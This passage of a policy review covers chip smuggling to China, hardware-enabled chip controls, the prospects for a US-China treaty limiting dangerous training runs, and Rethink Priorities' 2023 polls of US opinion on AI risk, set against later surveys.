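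Trade records also suggest diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that there is no evidence of diversion. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, contradicted him, according to Quartz.

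The forecast was made under rules that changed almost at once. Grunewald and Aird had written that smuggling would grow if the government tightened the thresholds, and the government tightened them that same month. In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further than their idea of licences for transit countries, proposing to cap imports for a long list of countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, at about 50,000 H100s each over three years, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes. In April the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in May it dropped the proposed caps. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in the three months after the H20 rule began. Washington lifted that rule in July, Beijing then limited H20 imports itself, and by April 2026 the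 US controls had loosened again on paper.

### Building the controls into the chip

Onni Aarne of the AIGS team worked on chip features known as hardware-enabled mechanisms. One such feature would let a chip prove its identity, making it harder to fool inspectors with dummy servers. Another would stop a chip from working for unauthorized users, making theft much less profitable. Aarne set out the case for these mechanisms with Fist and Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024).

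Their design puts a security module on each data-centre chip. Before the chip runs, the module checks that the chip's software is genuine and up to date and that the chip has a current operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Without a current licence, the chip won't work. If investigators learn that a smuggler has a batch of chips, the manufacturer or regulator can decline to renew their licences.

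The same hardware could let a developer prove facts about its work, such as how much computation a training run used. A protected area of the chip would record such facts and sign the record, so that an outsider could trust it without seeing the model or the data. Two countries that do not trust each other could use this to check compliance with a treaty. Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses something similar to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check that the chips in its data centres are sound.

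The main weakness is physical access, because companies rarely design commercial security features to withstand a government laboratory that has the chip and plenty of time. Aarne and his co-authors distinguished tamper-evident hardware, which shows inspectors that someone has interfered with it, from tamper-proof hardware, which would make inspections less necessary. They thought leading firms could achieve adequate security in 18 months to four years. Even then, the mechanisms would not affect chips already in China or those that Huawei makes there.

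Engineers have since proposed stronger versions. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues designed theirs with international governance in mind. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each checking for authorisation, so that an attacker could not bypass the system by defeating a single component.

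Politicians have so far taken up the simplest idea, checking where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that this could also help honest buyers, because they could easily show that they had not passed their chips on. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. That would help catch smugglers, but it falls far short of using chips to verify what their owners are doing.

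### Would the United States and China agree?

In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), Oliver Guest, who covered China for the team, considered an agreement that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Inspectors and mechanisms built into chips would check compliance. Guest assessed how feasible such an agreement was, but did not try to settle whether it would be a good thing.

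Guest thought the agreement was out of reach until a "risk awareness moment". His *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023) defines this as a point after which concern is so high that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". A disaster or a popular book could cause one. Guest gave a 90% chance that the agreement would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and a 60% chance that it would need one among the general public. One worried country might be enough, since it could offer the other something in return for joining.

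If elites and the public in both countries had reached this point, and at least ten people were working full time to promote the agreement, Guest thought there was a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted. He gave a 70% chance that serious talks with China would then follow, for a combined chance of about 40%. He expected a signed agreement to take around four years, with a range of two to eight.

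Guest arrived at four years by averaging the negotiating times of five groups of past agreements, which gave 4.5 years, and then shortening the result because frightened governments would hurry. One group, the nuclear safeguards agreements that richer countries made with the International Atomic Energy Agency, averaged 9.4 years. Without it, the weighted average falls to 3.3 years. Guest did not estimate how likely the awareness moment was or how much time there would be afterwards, so his figures do not provide an overall forecast.

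If a risk awareness moment is defined as the point at which extreme measures become possible, then saying that extreme measures require one is nearly a tautology. The concept would be more useful if observers could identify the moment by some independent sign, such as a level of concern in polls or a vote in a legislature.

Without such a sign, events since 2023 are hard to judge. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. Their officials held a first formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of these steps limits training runs. In the spring of 2023, Guest thought various audiences were only moving closer to an awareness moment. Even if that moment had come then, his range for a signature would run until 2031.

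One of his side remarks has held up better. He wrote that governments might regulate some actors' access to compute because of geopolitical rivalry, even without much fear of AI itself, and the disputes over the H20 chip fit that well. Researchers have meanwhile kept working on treaty terms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which thanks Guest for his comments, proposes strict oversight of any AI development above a set amount of compute, with a network of national safety institutes that could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

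### Does it matter how many chips China has?

Much of this effort was arguably irrelevant, because any legal regime strong enough to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to include China. If China joins, its government can regulate the chips in the country. If it refuses, it will eventually make or buy enough chips anyway. Grunewald and Aird came close to conceding that China could regulate its own chips. They warned that smuggling could leave some of the most advanced AI systems outside Western regulation, but added in a footnote that Chinese law would apply to those systems.

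The best reply is that a treaty limiting large training runs only works if each side can tell roughly how many chips the other has. Epoch's range for smuggled compute spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than fifty times Grunewald and Aird's threshold of 25,000 chips. The Chinese government might be able to count the smuggled chips, since selling them inside China is legal, but the US government would have to believe the count. The countries that need such a treaty are those that distrust each other, and smuggled chips are a much bigger obstacle for them than for countries that trust each other.

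Guest estimates that a treaty would take years to negotiate even after both countries had become seriously alarmed, and the amount of compute in China affects how close the race is in the meantime. A shortage of compute might make China more willing to sign, or it might convince Beijing that the treaty was a way to lock in an American lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that controls alone can even give the United States much time. The case for tracking chips therefore looks stronger than the case for denying them to China, and a registry or a location check would be worth having even if the export controls were not.

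## The polls of the US public

Jamie Elsey, David Moss and Willem Sleegers produced three studies of US public opinion on AI in 2023. They were survey researchers in a department separate from the AIGS team that works across all of RP's causes. Unlike the survey of AI governance experts, these studies covered ordinary adults, most of whom were probably new to the subject. Their views matter to AI governance because whether Congress will pay for chip inspectors, or a president will sign a treaty with China, depends partly on what voters will accept.

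The polls are relevant to the team's work on policy. Michael Aird gave growing public worry about AI as one reason for the AIGS team to pay more attention to governments. Oliver Guest thought that a treaty on dangerous training runs might well have to wait until the public in at least one country was alarmed. Polls are an obvious way to check how close the public is to being alarmed, if the answers mean what they seem to mean.

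### From paid volunteers to a national estimate

For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) recruited 2,523 adults on 14 April 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They advertised a survey about "current attitudes", without mentioning AI, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. The survey took about five minutes and paid £0.75. It included two attention checks to catch people who weren't reading the questions, and Elsey and Moss analysed the answers of the 2,444 respondents who completed the survey and passed both.

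Prolific's users are not a random sample of the country, so Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a method for estimating a population's opinion from an unrepresentative sample. The regression estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. Poststratification then weights the model's prediction for each combination of traits by that combination's share of the population, which Elsey and Moss took mostly from Census Bureau data.

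As an invented example, suppose 40% of younger people and 60% of older people support a policy, and 80% of the sample is younger. The raw result is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60, or 44%. If half the population is younger, the corrected estimate is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60, or 50%.

Two groups would not require a regression, but RP's list of traits produces many thousands of combinations, far more than it had respondents, so most combinations had no respondents. The multilevel model fills these gaps using data from respondents who share some of the same traits.

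MRP cannot correct for differences between people in a group who take the survey and those who don't. In the invented example, suppose 50% of all younger people support the policy, but only 40% of those on Prolific do. True support is then 55%, but MRP still gives 50%. The same could happen in polls about AI if people who do online studies are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and party.

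Elsey and Moss acknowledged that no adjustment removes every bias of this kind. They tested for one such bias by reweighting the sample by how often people used the internet, and the results hardly changed. If anything, infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI. The survey could not reach the roughly 7% of adults who never go online.

### Support for caution, but little worry

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. 70% said a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% said it should not.

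Supporters of the pause outnumbered opponents in every demographic group examined. Women were more supportive than men, although they were more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of an FDA-style regulator, but support for a pause did not clearly differ by party.

About 72% of the same respondents worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and 48% expected it to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for a 50-year period. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

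These views are compatible, just as most people want aircraft inspected but few spend the day worrying about crashes. Elsey and Moss expected the public to be receptive to well-designed regulation, but thought more extreme positions might have little mass appeal.

Respondents to the Rethink Priorities poll could pick only one cause, as a member of the survey team pointed out in the comments on the forum version, so the 4% does not measure how many people take the risk seriously. If AI was many people's second choice, it could rank quite high overall and still get 4%.

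### Three ways to summarise a guess

At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI researchers and executives signed it. On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new Prolific sample and analysed 2,407 responses by the same method. It estimated that 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed. Elsey and Moss cautioned that agreement with a statement like this may not mean support for any particular policy.

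Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean estimate was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common was about 1%.

The mean, median and most common answer can differ widely within the same set of answers. If five people say 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%, the mean is 26%, the median is 15% and the most common answer is 1%. A few high answers pull the mean up, and the low answers can't go below zero to balance them. A headline saying that Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction would report the mean correctly but give a poor idea of what most people think. RP estimated that 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

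The median is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 polls, notes that another survey produced a median estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100. It argues that people's real estimate must be well below 15%, because they consider several other threats bigger.

That argument depends on people's estimates being consistent with each other, and they often aren't. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the human race coming to an end. In the same poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing this, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Naming a cause seems to have made people more concerned.

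### Why people disagreed with the statement

RP then asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers on the CAIS statement. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Lance Bush and Moss sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. A comment could fall under several themes. The most common, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up often. Other themes were that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%), that it was not a threat yet (21.6%), and that it would stay under human control (8.8%).

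RP did not weight these figures, so they describe only 342 people, not the US public. RP's press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), also wrongly gives 7.9% as the figure for "not yet"; 7.9% is the share who mentioned both that theme and other priorities.

Many of these people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, so they might still have supported regulating AI. The comments may also explain why the 18-to-24 group disagreed most with the CAIS statement in June, even though younger people had been more inclined than older people in April to think extinction from AI likely. Among those who disagreed in the follow-up, 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Some young people may have taken AI seriously but considered climate change more serious. Moss warned, however, that people's stated reasons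 may be after-the-fact rationalisations.

### How the wording moved the answers

YouGov polled people on the pause before RP did. Its first question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter and cited their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those asked, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it. YouGov then randomly assigned people in a second sample to one of three wordings. Support was 57% and opposition 22% when the question included no arguments, 61% and 19% with the original wording, and 60% and 20% when the critics' case was added.

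YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But support under the original wording had fallen eight points within the month, more than the gap between any two of the three versions. The second poll asked its questions in a different order and covered only citizens, and the letter was no longer recent news.

Elsey and Moss mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed, which may be why they found less support. They also recorded 20% of respondents as neutral. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause in RP's poll, compared with 72% to 76% across YouGov's three wordings. The lead for a pause was therefore fairly robust, but its size varied between polls.

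The results on good and harm were much further apart. In January 2023 Monmouth University (2023) interviewed 805 adults by telephone. Only 9% said AI would do more good than harm, 41% said more harm, and 46% said about equal amounts. RP's figures three months later were 48%, 31% and 19%.

Elsey and Moss suggested several possible reasons. Monmouth had polled earlier, with fewer respondents, and RP had offered finer gradations of good and harm. Monmouth had also described AI as computers "able to think for themselves", which might bring hostile robots to mind.

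Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, far too small to account for a 39-point gap. A change in opinion this large within three months also seems unlikely, since Monmouth's results had barely changed since 2015. The middle answer doesn't explain the whole gap either, because among respondents who chose a side, 18% of Monmouth's expected more good, compared with 61% of RP's.

The remaining possible explanations are the description of AI and the kind of people in the sample. The sample deserves more suspicion than Elsey and Moss gave it. The two polls asked nearly the same question about an FDA-style regulator, but Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against, while RP found 70% and 21%. Monmouth drew a random sample and RP relied on volunteers, a difference that MRP may not have fully corrected. People may also answer differently on the telephone.

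Questions about extinction produced an even wider range of results within a few months:

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January 2023 | At least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence | 55% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | At least somewhat likely that AI will do so, with no time limit | 44% |
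| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |

The results in this table vary widely, so an advocate could pick a figure to suit an argument. The polls even disagree about which age group was more worried. In Monmouth's poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried about the threat to human existence, compared with 46% of those under 35. In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

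### Opinions people may not have had

Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary and warned that they might reflect "pseudo-opinions", answers people give when asked about something they had no view on. The contradictory results on age are what one would expect if such answers were common. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. Opinions this lightly held may not affect how anyone votes, and a campaign or a news story could easily change them.

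AI Impacts also said that RP and other pollsters "may have agendas". This concern has some basis, since RP housed a team that wanted governments to act on AI, and Peter Wildeford, who ran RP with Marcus Davis, reviewed drafts of all three reports. The follow-up study discussed how to communicate AI risk more effectively, and the press release put support for regulation in its headline.

But any agenda is more likely to show in the headline than in the data. Elsey and Moss had made YouGov's question less favourable to the pause, and they published figures that were awkward for anyone campaigning on extinction, including the 4% and the low level of daily worry.

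### What has changed since 2023

Rethink Priorities has continued to ask about worry over AI in Pulse, a larger, recurring survey of US adults. From the second wave, which had about 5,600 respondents between February and April 2025, it estimated that 56% worried only a little or not at all, down from 72% in April 2023. Most of the rise in worry had occurred by the first wave in mid-2024. Respondents tended to agree that AI posed significant danger (an average of 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3) and to disagree slightly that developers should speed up AI development (−0.3). They agreed more with concerns about bias and privacy (1.4), and those concerned about one kind of risk tended to be concerned about the other.

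Support for caution has lasted. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults in September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This result is consistent with support for a pause, though people who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily want one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

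RP's finding that more people expected good than harm looks out of date, and may have been unusual even in 2023. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer.

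Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether they are more concerned or excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned had already jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. RP's poll asked people to forecast AI's good and harm, which is a different question, so the two pollsters could both have been right. Still, Pew's figures make it hard to conclude that a hopeful public turned against AI after RP's poll.

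In a different series, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. According to Semafor, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40%; among those aged 18 to 29, it rose to nearly half.

Opinion differed more by party in these polls than in RP's question on the pause. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share who trusted AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Still, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.
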